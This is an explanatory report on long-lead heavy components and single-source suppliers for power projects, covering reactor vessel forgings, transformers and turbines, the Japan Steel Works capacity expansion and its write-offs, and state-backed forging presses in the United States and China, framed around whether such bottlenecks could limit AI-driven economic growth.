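# Long-lead heavy components and single-source suppliers in megaprojects

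## What long-lead components are and how they can hold up a project

A long-lead component is a part that a buyer must order years before a project can use it, often before the project has approval. In the power industry, the main ones are reactor pressure vessels, large power transformers and heavy gas turbines. They come from a few specialised plants worldwide, and delivery may take two to six years.

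Those waits matter to forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) because industry might still have to wait for a few heavy parts even if AI systems supplied all the planning and engineering it could use. In some models, an automated economy doubles its output as often as once a year. "AI timescales" is shorthand for the doubling times in these models, which range from months to roughly two years. If output doubled every two years, it would quadruple during a four-year wait for a part. If it doubled every year, it would grow sixteenfold.

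Whether such growth could happen depends on why buyers have to wait. Part of the delay is physical, because a steel ingot of several hundred tonnes takes a long time to heat and cool, whoever designed it. Part is the time it takes to build a factory and get its products approved. The rest comes from the maker's choice not to expand, which better engineering alone would not change.

### The vessel, the transformer and the turbine

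A reactor pressure vessel is the thick steel vessel that holds a nuclear reactor's core and coolant, so the reactor cannot be fuelled without it. In the most common type of reactor, the coolant is water, which stays liquid at around 300 °C only because the vessel keeps it under pressure. In the Xe-100, a design by the American company X-energy, the coolant is helium, and Power Magazine describes the vessel as the main barrier that keeps the hot gas in.

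A large power transformer is a custom-built machine that changes the voltage of electricity in bulk, and is commonly defined as having a rating of 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or more. At a power station, a "generator step-up" transformer raises the generator's voltage to that of the transmission lines. At the far end, other transformers lower it for a city or a data centre. A finished power station cannot send out the electricity it generates without its step-up transformer.

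A heavy gas turbine is a large stationary engine for power stations that is not derived from an aircraft engine. Stephen Lynch and Jacqueline O'Connor, mechanical engineers at Penn State, explain that the machine takes in air, compresses it, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas expand through rows of blades, which turn a shaft that can drive a generator. Many gas-fired stations also use the exhaust to raise steam for a second turbine, which cannot run without the gas turbine.

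### The critical path

Some tasks in a project cannot start until others finish. The critical path is the longest chain of such tasks, and its length sets the earliest date the project can finish.

In a hypothetical power station project, permits and site preparation take 12 months, foundations another 10, and buildings, pipes and cables another 14, so the site is ready after 36 months. The developer orders the transformer on the first day, but it doesn't arrive until month 44, so the finished site sits idle for eight months. Installing and testing the transformer takes another four months, and the station opens in month 48.

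If AI halves all the site work, to 18 months, the station still opens in month 48, and the site stands idle for 26 months instead of eight. If the delivery time is halved instead, the transformer arrives 22 months earlier, in month 22, but the station opens only eight months earlier, in month 40, because the 36 months of site work become the critical path. The developer needs both reductions to open the station in month 26.

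Another remedy is to order the transformer eight months before site work begins. Nuclear developers routinely order parts much further ahead. They usually order large forgings and similar parts five to ten years before installation, depending on the supplier's backlog, according to *Regulatory Considerations in Pre-Licensing Engagement for Long-Lead Item Requests* (2023) by the SMR Regulators' Forum, a group of national nuclear regulators. Buyers often sign before the regulator has finished assessing the design. They do so at their own commercial risk, because the regulator may still refuse the part, for instance if it does not fully fit the final design.

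That risk is large enough that buyers look for someone to share it. S&P Global's *US DOE might finance long-lead nuclear reactor components for utility group* (2026) describes five or six American utilities that were seeking federal loan guarantees to order heavy parts for up to ten AP1000s, large reactors designed by Westinghouse. Five special-purpose companies would each buy sets of components, and a utility that decided to build would take over one of the companies. Mesut Uzman of Fermi America, which also hopes to build AP1000s, put the wait for reactor vessels and steam generators at 42 to 54 months.

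Ordering early takes a long wait off the critical path if a buyer foresees the need and will risk money on it. This is harder on AI timescales, because buyers would have to order now for an economy several times larger without knowing what will need to be built. AI might help by providing better forecasts, but buyers would still have to pay deposits.

### Queue, production, testing and transport

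Lead time runs from order to delivery and has four parts: waiting behind earlier orders, manufacturing, testing, and transporting a load that may weigh hundreds of tonnes. Buyers and analysts mostly quote the total, so a lead time of four years could mean a slow process or a long queue.

Changes in lead times help to separate production time from queueing time. According to NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put transformer lead times at around 50 weeks in 2021 and an average of 120 weeks in 2024. For large units the range was 80 to 210 weeks. If making, testing and shipping a transformer fitted into 50 weeks in 2021, most of the extra 70 weeks was probably spent queueing, either at the transformer factory or at the makers of its steel and other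 materials. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) still reports lead times of up to four years for high-capacity units.

A simple formula connects the queue to the factory's output. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, state it as L = λW, where L is the average number of items in a system, λ (lambda) is the average number arriving per unit of time, and W is the average time each item spends there. The reasoning is short. Record how many orders a factory has on its books each day over a long period T, and add up all the waiting. The total is the average number of orders multiplied by the length of the period, L × T. It is also the number of orders that passed through, N, multiplied by their average wait, W. So L × T = N × W, and since N/T is the rate of arrival, dividing by T gives the law. Where orders leave a factory as fast as they come in, output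 can stand in for arrivals:

waiting time = backlog ÷ output rate

The backlog here is the firm orders the factory has taken but not yet delivered. If a shop makes four reactor vessels a year and has a backlog of twelve, the wait is 12 ÷ 4, or three years.

| The invented shop | Orders on the books | Vessels made per year | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 12 | 4 | 3 years |
| Output doubles | 12 | 8 | 1.5 years |
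| Buyers double their orders | 24 | 4 | 6 years |
| Both | 24 | 8 | 3 years |

The three-year wait includes production time. If each vessel takes 18 months to make, then by the same law 4 × 1.5, or six, are under construction at any moment. The other six orders have not started, so half of the wait is queue and half is production. If the shop doubles its output by adding an identical second line, it can work on all twelve vessels at once and the queue disappears, but each vessel still takes 18 months. Reducing the wait further would require a faster way of making each vessel, since a third line would not shorten production time.

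Double ordering has the opposite effect and can make the quoted wait longer than the real one. Imagine a second shop just like the first, also with twelve orders. All 24 buyers get nervous and place a spare order at the other shop, planning to cancel whichever vessel would come later. Both shops now have 24 orders and quote six years. Once the cancellations come in, the real wait is three years, as before. In the meantime, the six-year quotes have given other buyers a reason to order early too.

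Buyers have behaved like this in other industries. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, describe how customers who feared a shortage of memory chips in the 1980s ordered from several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the rest. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, orders surged, and the company could not tell real demand from phantom orders. Many resellers cancelled when the rationing ended, which cost Hewlett-Packard millions of dollars in excess stock and unnecessary capacity. Lee and colleagues regard this behaviour as rational, which suggests that it will recur wherever a supplier rations. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, a study of one supplier and 73 stores over 1,370 days, found that scarcity at the supplier set off runs of stockpiling, which raised the study's measures of order swings by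 6 to 19 per cent.

Unlike a printer, however, a gas turbine is expensive to order and to cancel. Buyers typically pay for a slot reservation, which holds a future place in the factory's schedule, before they place a firm order. SupplyChainBrain's *AI Boom Has European Buyers Paying Extra to Secure Gas Turbines* puts the price at 10 to 15 per cent of the turbine's cost for about six months. At the German maker Siemens Energy, more than 90 per cent of reservations become contracts. This suggests that there are few phantom orders, though the figure covers only one company in a rising market, where few buyers have had a reason to cancel.

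According to Little and Graves, Little's law requires that the backlog be about the same size at the start and end of the period, that the average age of waiting orders hold steady, and that every order end in delivery. Cancelled orders violate the last condition, and a boom violates the first. The energy writer Mark Jaffe (2026) reported that GE Vernova signed 20 gigawatts of turbine orders and reservations in a quarter when it shipped three gigawatts. In such a market, dividing backlog by output gives the wait a new buyer would face if output never changed.

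### Lead time and expansion time

Output changes over time, but how fast it can change is separate from how long buyers now wait. Expansion time is the time from the decision to add capacity to the first accepted output from that capacity.

In the invented shop, suppose new orders come in at eight a year and the owners decide to build the second line, which takes two years. Over those two years the shop takes sixteen orders and delivers eight vessels, so the backlog grows from twelve to twenty. Dividing backlog by output gives a wait of five years on the day before the new line opens and two and a half years on the day after. Nobody could have worked out the two-year expansion time from the length of the queue.

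Something similar happened with nuclear forgings. Japan Steel Works, then the leading producer, had a waiting list of up to eight years, according to World Nuclear News' *More forgings for USEPR*. Yet Nuclear Engineering International reported that the company began expanding in 2008 and completed a new forging shop with a 14,000-tonne press in April 2010. The full expansion took longer than two years, because the new shop still had to produce an accepted forging. Even so, the waiting list is poor evidence that capacity takes eight years to build.

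It is just as easy to assume wrongly that short delivery times mean production can expand quickly. A factory with few orders can deliver quickly and still need many years to add capacity if demand jumps. Slow expansion is the more serious problem for growth on AI timescales. An economy that doubles every two years needs twice as many vessels and transformers every two years, unless people find ways to use fewer, so a short queue would soon become long.

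Makers may let queues grow even if they could add capacity faster than the queue clears. One reason, suggested by Hewlett-Packard's experience, is that a maker that builds for phantom orders ends up with an idle factory. NIAC found that past cycles had left transformer manufacturers wary of adding capacity, even once it was evident that the latest shortage was more than a normal cycle.

### Why there is often only one supplier

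A single-source supplier is the only plant that a buyer can in practice use for a part, because no other plant is able or approved to make it. A buyer may have only one such supplier even when several companies around the world make the part. Only a few facilities can produce the very large forgings that an AP1000 reactor needs, and none is in the United States. S&P Global reported that one company, Doosan Enerbility, is the main supplier of the design's heavy forged equipment.

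Small markets are one cause. *The Gas Turbine Industry is Gaining Altitude*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, put world production of gas turbines for electricity at $8 billion in 2021, against $51.1 billion for aircraft engines. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, have taken about 90 per cent of heavy-duty turbine orders since 2015, according to Argus Media. A developer who has designed a power station around one company's model cannot easily switch to another's. Transformers sell in larger numbers, but buyers order so many types that the market for each is small. Utility Dive cites a count of more than 80,000 types in the US power system.

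Costly equipment discourages new suppliers from entering a small market, because a newcomer must recover the price of a press or a high-voltage test hall from a handful of sales a year. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* attributes the limited number of suppliers to the capital needed to enter the business.

Approval requirements also limit who can supply a component. A plant that makes reactor vessels needs certification under Section III of the ASME code, the American rulebook for nuclear components. Buyers add restrictions of their own. Chad Edinger, a manager at the utility TPU, told the American Public Power Association that TPU had "boxed itself in" to one manufacturer with its own standards, which it has since broadened. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, says in Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* that there is no shortage at all and that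 the bottleneck is utilities' vendor lists and qualification rules. He says he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings, compared with an average wait of 128 weeks for power transformers in mid-2025. Tarver earns 12 to 15 per cent on what he sells, and Power Magazine could not readily confirm his account. It added that many utilities have sound reasons for their standards and tests. Still, TPU's experience suggests that he is right about some buyers. They could gain a second source by changing their paperwork, which would not relieve a shortage of forging presses.

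Skill is the hardest cause to measure. Workers learn much of it by practice and cannot easily write it down. NIAC traced the transformer industry's labour shortage partly to the demands of training. In gas turbines, Lynch and O'Connor of Penn State attributed the delays to how few foundries can make the superalloys, coatings and blades, each grown as a single crystal of metal, for the hottest parts of the machine. A new entrant can buy furnaces, but it may need years of rejected castings before its blades are good enough to sell. It is unclear how much AI could shorten this learning, since so little of what experienced foundries know is written down.

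## Reactor vessel forgings and the Japan Steel Works queue of 2008

In 2008, power companies were planning dozens of new reactors, and the largest designs needed steel parts that only the Japan Steel Works plant in Muroran, Hokkaido, could make in a single piece. The plant could supply about four reactors a year, and many people in the industry expected this to limit nuclear construction worldwide. The company then tripled its capacity, but most of the expected orders never came.

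A forging is a piece of metal that a press or hammer has squeezed into shape, usually while hot. An ultra-heavy forging starts as an ingot of several hundred tonnes. A reactor vessel consists of several large forgings, with rings for the wall and domes for the top and bottom. A fabricator welds them together and lines them with stainless steel.

### From scrap steel to a finished ring

The Muroran steelmakers begin by melting scrap in an electric furnace. They fill five ladles with 120 tonnes of molten steel each, blow argon through it to remove impurities and add other metals to harden it, the Japan Times reported in 2008. They also have to keep out copper and phosphorus, which make a vessel wall more likely to turn brittle as neutrons from the core strike it. Japan Steel Works does this by using very pure raw materials and removing gas from the steel twice, according to *Manufacturing of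 Low Neutron Irradiation Embrittlement Sensitivity Core Region Shells* (Kusuhashi, Tanaka and colleagues, 2009).

Hydrogen is the most troublesome gas. Molten steel can hold 5 to 12 parts per million, but solid steel at room temperature holds only about 0.1, according to a paper on cracks in forgings by US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff. As the metal cools, the surplus collects at tiny flaws as high-pressure gas, which can crack the steel from inside up to 20 days after forging. Steelmakers often pour the ingot inside a vacuum tank, where the falling stream breaks into droplets and releases much of its gas. Getting below 1.5 parts per million is still very hard, and the usual limit for sensitive steels is 1.5 to 2.

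Next the ingot has to solidify. *Calculation of the Total Solidification Time for the 230t Large Steel Ingot* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2013) gives 46 hours for a 230-tonne ingot, almost exactly how long the plant waited before removing the mould. The time rises roughly with the square of the thickness, because heat from the centre has farther to travel. A 600-tonne ingot of the same shape is 1.38 times as thick, so it would take about 1.9 times as long (1.38²), or about 87 hours. Better planning can shorten this time only slightly, unless the designer accepts a smaller ingot.

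Impurities gather in the steel that solidifies last, so the forge cuts off the top of the ingot and sometimes removes the core. This and later machining remove a lot of metal. *Manufacturing of Large and Integral-Type Steel Forgings for Nuclear Steam Supply System* (Kawaguchi, Tsukada and colleagues, 1986) describes a 238-tonne flange that required a 570-tonne ingot.

A furnace then heats the ingot to around 1,250 °C, and the press squashes it lengthways to make it wider. To make a ring, the crew punches or cuts a hole through the middle and stretches the hollow block over a steel bar, which thins the wall. They can widen the ring further by squeezing the wall as it turns. The pressing closes bubbles in the metal and evens out its grain. The steel cools while the crew works, so it must be reheated between pressings. The Japan Times reported five rounds over three weeks.

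Much of the forging work depends on the crew's judgement. Yuki's *世界の原子力を支える日本のものづくり技術* (2013) recounts a visit to Muroran, where a foreman used hand signals to direct the crane and machine operators working around a glowing 250-tonne ingot. Japan Steel Works M&E, the company's forging subsidiary, told Japan's industry ministry that it could not write a manual for the work because products and designs vary so much, and that new workers had to learn by doing it (*日本製鋼所M&Eにおける原子力発電所部材への取り組み*, 2021).

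After pressing, the forge may hold the part at a controlled temperature to prevent hydrogen cracks, which also takes longer for thicker steel. The NRC staff cite data in which driving out hydrogen by heat takes almost 300 hours, and they call the method impractical for thick sections, which is why forges rely so much on the vacuum to remove hydrogen. The forge then usually quenches the part, cooling it quickly to harden it, and reheats it to make it less brittle.

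Machinists cut the surface smooth enough for ultrasonic testing and finish the part afterwards. Inspectors send ultrasound through the steel and measure the echoes. They reject a forging if a flaw returns as strong an echo as the far wall would, or if the far wall's echo disappears. They also check the finished surface with magnetic particles and break test pieces to measure strength and toughness. Rough milling alone can take hundreds of hours. Researchers at Nuclear AMRC, a British manufacturing research centre, cut that time by more than 40 per cent for one large forging.

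The whole sequence took 11 months for one of the largest parts. *High intensity forging for nuclear applications* (2007) describes a nozzle shell, the thick ring to which the coolant pipes connect, which Japan Steel Works made from a 500-tonne ingot. It was for the first EPR, a large reactor by the French company Areva, at Olkiluoto in Finland. If milling took, say, 500 hours, then solidification, three weeks of pressing, 300 hours of hydrogen treatment and the milling would add up to about two months. The other nine months went on further heat treatment, finishing, testing and any waiting in between. Some of that time was unavoidable because thick steel heats and cools slowly. But this was the first large part the company had made on a new press, and later ones may have gone faster.

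The buyer then has to wait for the fabricator. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which makes vessels from forgings it buys, aimed to cut the time for a vessel from three years to two as it added floor space and tools, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Heavy Manufacturing of Power Plants*. If that target was realistic, at least one of the three years was not physically necessary.

### Why designers want one large piece

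Reactor designers could avoid the biggest ingots by welding smaller forgings together, but inspectors then have to check the welds for as long as the reactor runs. Yuki reports that a one-piece part makes the vessel sounder and quicker to build, and that easier inspections expose inspectors to less radiation.

The World Nuclear Association estimates that an older reactor might need 2,000 tonnes of forgings, and a newer EPR or AP1000 about twice as much. It says that the vessels of very large reactors require, or are best made with, presses of 14,000 to 15,000 tonnes that can take ingots of 500 to 600 tonnes.

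The largest forgings are probably best made with a 14,000-tonne press, but don't strictly require one. In a presentation to Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, *室蘭製作所における原子力発電機器用鍛鋼品の取組み*, Sato (2009) shows that Muroran's largest ingot grew from 250 tonnes in 1968 to 600 tonnes in 1986, but that the plant did not get its first 14,000-tonne press until 2003. It must therefore have forged the 570-tonne ingot of the 1980s on a smaller press, probably the 10,000-tonne one installed in 1940. The ability to cast a sound ingot of that size may have been scarcer than the press. In the 1970s, American forges had 8,000-tonne presses and could handle 300-tonne ingots. The World Nuclear Association says that they never upgraded much, partly because they had no attached steelworks that could supply 600 tonnes of hot steel.

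Such presses are rare mainly because the world needs so few. One press typically makes about four vessels a year alongside other work, so three could meet demand if ten or twelve reactors were started each year. World Nuclear News' *Sheffield Forgemasters invests in heavy presses* (2008) put the price of a 15,000-tonne press at only £70 million, or about $140 million. But a forge also needs cranes, furnaces and heat-treatment shops to match, and skilled people to run them, and two decades with few reactor orders had left fewer companies with these. Mizia (2008), in *Next Generation Nuclear Plant Reactor Pressure Vessel Acquisition Strategy*, found so few qualified suppliers that he advised the US government to order at least ten years before construction.

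### Four reactors a year

In July 2005, Japan Steel Works' president, Masahisa Nagata, ruled out large investments because he expected orders to fall to less than half their peak, according to The Shashi's *Expanding steelmaking and forging capacity at Muroran, tilting to large nuclear forgings*, a compilation of company histories. But in May 2007, World Nuclear News' *Japan Steel Works prepares for orders* (2007) reported that the company would invest 40 billion yen over two financial years, compared with 10 billion in the year before. The 40 billion yen was for the whole group, which also makes plastics machinery and weapons.

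UniStar Nuclear Energy, an American venture, reserved forging slots in 2006 for a reactor that it did not expect to complete until 2015. By early 2008, The Japan Times reported, utilities were making down payments of $100 million on parts they would not need for years. Japan Steel Works claimed 80 per cent of the world market for large nuclear forgings. As of 2009, it was the only company that could make the vessel lid and three complicated steam generator parts for Westinghouse's AP1000.

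Japan Steel Works doubted that the boom would last. Its orders had plummeted after the German government pledged in 1998 to phase out nuclear power, and it had lost money for three years in a row. Ikuo Sato, then a manager at Muroran, told The Japan Times that the Bush administration was keen on nuclear plants, "but we wonder how many plants will actually be built."

In December 2008, Japan Steel Works, which had already begun to double its capacity, decided to triple it, as World Nuclear News reported in *Japan Steel Works to triple capacity*. The decision followed an agreement to supply Areva with large forgings until at least 2016, and Areva bought 1.3 per cent of the company's shares. The two phases of the expansion would cost a total of 80 billion yen (about $840 million).

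That commitment was more than six times the company's annual sales of large nuclear components. In the year to March 2009, orders at its power division rose 40 per cent to 59.9 billion yen, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear component orders bolster JSW results*. But the division's sales were only 36.5 billion yen, of which large nuclear components made up about a third, or some 12 billion. Sato, by now a managing director, listed the risk of large investments among the company's challenges in his 2009 presentation.

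### How long the expansion took

| Date | Step | Reactor sets per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Capacity before the expansion | 4 |
| By early 2008 | Company begins to double capacity | about 8 planned |
| December 2008 | Company decides to triple capacity by mid-2012 | 12 planned |
| Spring 2010 | First phase complete, including a second 14,000-tonne press; cost 50 billion yen | rising |
| 2011 | Second phase due; budget 30 billion yen | 12 |
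| Mid-2012 | Buyers due to feel the full effect | 12 |

A reactor set here means the vessel forgings and the main related parts, such as those for steam generators. The first phase was a new forging shop with the press, heavy cranes and heat-treatment equipment. World Nuclear News' *Links for the supply chain* put its cost at about $530 million. If the Sheffield price is a fair guide, the press accounted for roughly a quarter of that.

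Japan Steel Works first decided to expand between May 2007, when it announced the larger budget, and early 2008, when it was already doubling capacity. The press was ready in spring 2010. If a large part then took 11 months, like the nozzle shell for Olkiluoto, the first one would have been finished in about March 2011, three to four years after the decision. Tripling capacity was due to take three and a half years from the decision of December 2008, or about five years from the first move in 2007.

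This is quick compared with the waiting list of up to eight years, and fairly quick even on AI timescales, since an economy that doubles every two years takes 3.2 years to triple. But Muroran already had the site, the workforce and one such press, and had made forgings to American nuclear standards since 1974, advantages a new entrant would lack. To keep up with an economy growing that fast, Muroran would also have had to start the next tripling before it finished this one.

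### Orders after 2011

The second press had been running for about a year when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. Japan Steel Works soon expected orders to fill only 70 per cent of its enlarged capacity. It still hoped for 50 billion yen of overseas orders that financial year, mainly from France and China, according to World Nuclear News' *JSW optimistic over order book*.

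The recovery did not last. When Yuki visited in 2013, the company had been making about 70 per cent of its workforce take about two days off a month since May. Orders had fallen and electricity prices had risen, and the plant had moved its weekend to Sunday and Monday to save on power. Sato, who had wondered in 2008 how many plants the Americans would build, was still president when the company announced the write-downs that followed. In April 2016 it cut the book value of Muroran's fixed assets by 35.4 billion yen (*特別損失の計上、業績予想の修正に関するお知らせ*, 2016). A year later it expected to write off about 17.5 billion yen more (*特別損失の計上、通期連結業績予想の修正に関するお知らせ*, 2017).

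Together the two write-downs equalled about two-thirds of the expansion's planned cost, though the first also covered older equipment at Muroran. The company later took a third, and in *素形材・エネルギー事業に係る新会社設立の検討開始に関するお知らせ* (2018) it blamed a shrinking market and fiercer competition since 2011. It considered moving the forging business into a new company to cut costs. By 2021 it had not worked on a new Japanese reactor for about 15 years, and most of its nuclear orders were for new reactors and replacement parts abroad.

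Demand has since returned. In July 2026 Japan Steel Works announced that it would double its capacity for nuclear parts by the year ending March 2029, compared with the year ending March 2026. *中期経営計画「JGP2028」アップデートに関するお知らせ* (2026) cites large reactors in Britain and France, projects in Poland and Bulgaria, and American plans for large and small reactors. Three months earlier the company had signed a memorandum with GE Vernova and Hitachi's nuclear venture on the BWRX-300, a small reactor. JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association, reports that the company expects part of the demand to come from AI's electricity use.

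Japan Steel Works plans to achieve this doubling mainly by hiring people and making better use of its existing equipment, with more automation in machining and inspection. It does not plan a third giant press, which suggests that the two it has are not the constraint. The increase will still take three years. Some of that time may reflect when customers want their parts, but the plant, which put much of its staff on short time in 2013, also has to find and train new workers.

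Reactor parts compete with turbine shafts for capacity at the Muroran plant. Data centres have caused a surge in demand for shafts from gas-fired power stations, and the company is raising its shaft capacity by half. A new manipulator, which holds and turns hot steel under the press, started work in April 2026. The company now expects sales of forgings and related products to reach 68 billion yen in the year to March 2029. Two years earlier, its target for that same year was 39 billion. With demand this difficult to predict, it is hard to blame Muroran's managers for not building capacity well in advance.

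### Was Muroran the limit?

In 2008, the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, thought that companies might build as many as 237 reactors by 2030, or about eleven a year. Mycle Schneider, an independent consultant, found it "amazing" that so many people had joined the boom without looking at the industrial side.

By Little's law, a new buyer's wait is the backlog divided by the rate of output. Suppose that buyers had ordered eleven sets a year from Muroran alone, starting in mid-2008 with no backlog. At an output of four sets a year, the backlog would have grown by seven a year, to 28 by mid-2012. A new buyer would have faced a wait of seven years (28 ÷ 4) just before the expanded capacity came into use, and two years and four months (28 ÷ 12) just after. The backlog would then have shrunk by only one set a year. The fear of a serious delay was therefore reasonable, if the orders came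 and nobody else could fill them.

Other suppliers were already filling some of the orders for forgings. Russia forged its own vessels. Sato's 2009 presentation lists sixteen kinds of forging for an EPR, and appears to show that Japan Steel Works supplied all sixteen for Olkiluoto but only nine for the next EPR, at Flamanville in France. Areva was also considering changing its design so that it could make the central part of the vessel from a 350-tonne ingot, which it could have cast itself after investing about $155 million. John Fees of Babcock & Wilcox, an American vessel maker, wanted to keep open the older method of welding two smaller forgings together. Neither option would have suited designers as well as a single large forging, but both limited how long they would have to wait for one.

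Nagata had said any competitor would need more than five years to catch up with his company's technology, and he was about right for the very largest forgings. Doosan, the South Korean forge, had a 17,000-tonne press running in 2010, but six years later it was still describing a prototype turbine shaft from a 650-tonne ingot, in Song, Kim and colleagues' *Development and Manufacturing Technology of Prototype Monoblock Low Pressure Rotor Shaft* (2016). But buyers did not wait for Doosan to match Muroran in everything, and it won the contracts for the vessels and steam generators of all four AP1000s that American utilities started to build. It also sells to China, one of the two countries Japan Steel Works had been counting on in 2011. World Nuclear News' *Further Chinese order for Doosan Enerbility forgings* (2026) reports a contract for steam generator parts for two more reactors at Laiyang.

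The forecasters were most wrong about demand. In February 2008 the Texas power producer NRG Energy, which had already reserved forging slots, put its application for two reactors on hold while it worked out prices with suppliers. It gave up on the project in 2011, and UniStar never built its reactor either. Utilities finished two of the four American AP1000s and abandoned the other two in 2017, long after Doosan had won the contracts for their vessels. At Olkiluoto, the nozzle shell was complete by 2007, but the reactor did not begin regular operation until 2023. Problems with financing, on-site construction and public support held these projects back far more than forgings did.

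This does not rule out forgings as a limit. Orders stopped before anyone could learn whether Muroran could deliver twelve sets a year, or how soon it could have expanded again. In an AI-driven boom where buyers had the money and could build quickly, the obstacles that kept the queue short after 2011 would be gone, and forges would have to grow for much longer than Muroran did.

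## Forging capacity built with state backing, from the 1950s American presses to China

Japan Steel Works took most of the risk of its expansion itself and had to write off much of the money. When a government pays, a manufacturer has less reason to hold back, so most of the remaining delay should come from building the forge and getting its products accepted. The United States paid for giant presses in the 1950s, China from about 2006 and Britain from 2021. The American and Chinese presses mostly took two to four years to build. But China First Heavy Industries ran its new press for more than seven years before finishing its first vessel for an AP1000 reactor, and Britain will need at least seven years to start up a press it bought ready-made.

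### The Air Force's ten presses

During the Second World War, German manufacturers formed light-metal aircraft parts on very large hydraulic presses. The Soviet Union took the biggest press afterwards, and the United States took some smaller ones. According to TIME's *production secret weapon*, from early 1952, the Russians put theirs to work and began building a 55,000-ton press to a German design, while an American programme lagged.

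That winter a House subcommittee approved an Air Force plan to spend $389 million on 20 forging and extrusion presses. An extrusion press squeezes metal through a shaped hole. The industrialist Henry J. Kaiser, who had campaigned for the presses for two and a half years, won a contract for a $17 million plant in Ohio to house two of them. Those two presses were to cost $14 million.

The Air Force eventually built only ten presses, four for forging and six for extrusion, for $279 million. The average budget per press had risen from about $19 million to $28 million.

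The two largest presses could each exert a force of 50,000 US tons, or about 45,000 tonnes. Mesta Machine built one for a plant in Cleveland, where the aluminium company Alcoa ran it under a lease. TIME's *Heavy-Duty Work* reported that it stood almost five storeys above ground, extended three more below, and started work in May 1955. Loewy Construction designed the other for Wyman-Gordon in Massachusetts, which began operating it that October, according to ASME's *#89 Wyman-Gordon 50,000-ton Hydraulic Forging Press*. Both presses started work three to four years after the subcommittee's approval. Most of that time probably went on designing and building the machines and their foundations, since Alcoa had only a letter of intent when the subcommittee voted.

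Wyman-Gordon's press made parts for the Boeing 747 in the 1960s, and both 50,000-ton presses were still in use in the 21st century.

The American presses of the 1950s are good evidence of how quickly industry can build giant machines, but weak evidence about nuclear steel. The forging presses squeezed light metal between shaped dies to make parts such as wing spars. A nuclear forge uses open dies, simple tools that press one part of a hot ingot at a time while the crew turns it. The Air Force's contractors did not have to cast sound 500-tonne steel ingots, and no nuclear regulator had to accept their work.

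### China's new presses

China already had large presses when it began to expand its forging capacity. Shanghai's first 12,000-tonne press dates from 1961, three years after a vice-minister, Shen Hong, wrote to Mao Zedong about the idea. The 1961 press still works beside a newer one, according to Shanghai Electric's *BRAND STORY* (2023).

Even so, China bought some reactor vessels abroad. World Nuclear News' *Doosan delivers to China* reported that Doosan made the vessel for the sixth reactor at Qinshan, although the reactor was a Chinese design with more than 70 per cent local content. The vessel was evidently harder to make in China than most other parts.

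In 2006 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, authorised large investments by three state-owned manufacturers. China First Heavy Industries must have started work on its 15,000-tonne press before the authorisation, because the press passed a test with hot steel on 30 December that year. *Important Advances of Technology and Engineering in China in 2006* (Su, 2007) reports that Chinese engineers designed, built and installed it. Shanghai Electric added a 16,500-tonne press in 2008, and Erzhong, in Sichuan, one of about 16,000 tonnes in 2009. If the 2006 authorisation covered those two presses, they took two to three years to complete.

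The presses were only part of the cost. The World Nuclear Association reports that China First Heavy Industries invested 5 billion yuan (roughly $730 million) to become the world's largest casting and forging base, and that Shanghai Electric had spent 6 billion yuan on two sites by mid-2009. Japan Steel Works planned to spend a similar amount, $840 million, so state backing did not make a heavy forge noticeably cheaper. State backing probably made the risk easier to bear, as did a broad customer base. Nuclear equipment accounts for only about 5 per cent of China First Heavy Industries' business, and the same presses can make turbine rotors and petrochemical vessels.

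### From a working press to an accepted vessel

China First Heavy Industries made its first forging for an AP1000 vessel in July 2007, about seven months after the press test. China's nuclear regulator supervised the work, and Westinghouse and Doosan helped. But the vessels for the first reactors at Sanmen and Haiyang came from Doosan, which used some of the Chinese company's forgings. The Sanmen vessel arrived from South Korea in July 2011.

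The first AP1000 vessel made in China was for the second Sanmen reactor. It passed its pressure test in June 2014, according to World Nuclear News' *China produces first AP1000 vessel*, and reached the site in August. By then the 15,000-tonne press had been running for seven and a half years.

China First Heavy Industries spent only some of those years learning to forge. Doosan, which had made vessels before, delivered its first to Sanmen about four years after the 2007 deal to build the reactors. China First Heavy Industries took about three years longer. Construction of the two Sanmen reactors began in the same year, so inexperience probably explains much of the difference, though the project was running late and may have given the company extra time. The company had already supplied easier-to-make vessels for another type of reactor, the CPR-1000, including one for a unit at Hongyanhe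 that began operating in 2013.

In June 2014, six years after its new press arrived, Shanghai Electric had still not delivered the vessel for the second reactor at Haiyang. In April 2013, after running its press for about four years, Erzhong received clearance to make forgings for the pressuriser of the CAP1400, an enlarged Chinese version of the AP1000.

Even experienced forges may reject many parts. Shanghai Electric's promotional history calls it "astonishing" that the company made 100 major nuclear castings and forgings in a row without a failure in 2022. If that was still astonishing 14 years after the new press started, failures must have been fairly common before.

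Approval of companies went faster. Six Chinese manufacturers held the N-stamp, ASME's certificate for nuclear work, at the end of 2009, and 26 held it by October 2011. Many companies can seek approval at the same time, so the number of approved suppliers can grow quickly once the first group is approved, even if each approval takes years.

### How far imports fell

The share of Chinese parts in a power station does not reliably show where its forgings came from. China Guangdong Nuclear Power Company raised that share from about 30 per cent for its first two reactors at Ling Ao to 83 per cent at Yangjiang, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear plans forge ahead*. But the Qinshan reactor had a Chinese share of more than 70 per cent even though its vessel was Korean.

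In June 2009 Dongfang, a maker of power equipment, shipped a 320-tonne vessel for Ling Ao, which World Nuclear News described as the first large vessel "completely made in China". Dongfang had signed a contract the year before to import large forgings from Japan Steel Works for vessels and steam generators, so some of the steel may well have been Japanese.

The World Nuclear Association estimates that Chinese factories can now make about ten sets of vessels and steam generators a year, more than twice as many as in 2007. The figures for the three big forging companies add up to sixteen, so a company's stated capacity is not a reliable guide to what it could deliver. China First Heavy Industries took on three of the first four vessels for the Hualong One, a Chinese design. Imports have fallen sharply but continue, as with Doosan's order for Laiyang.

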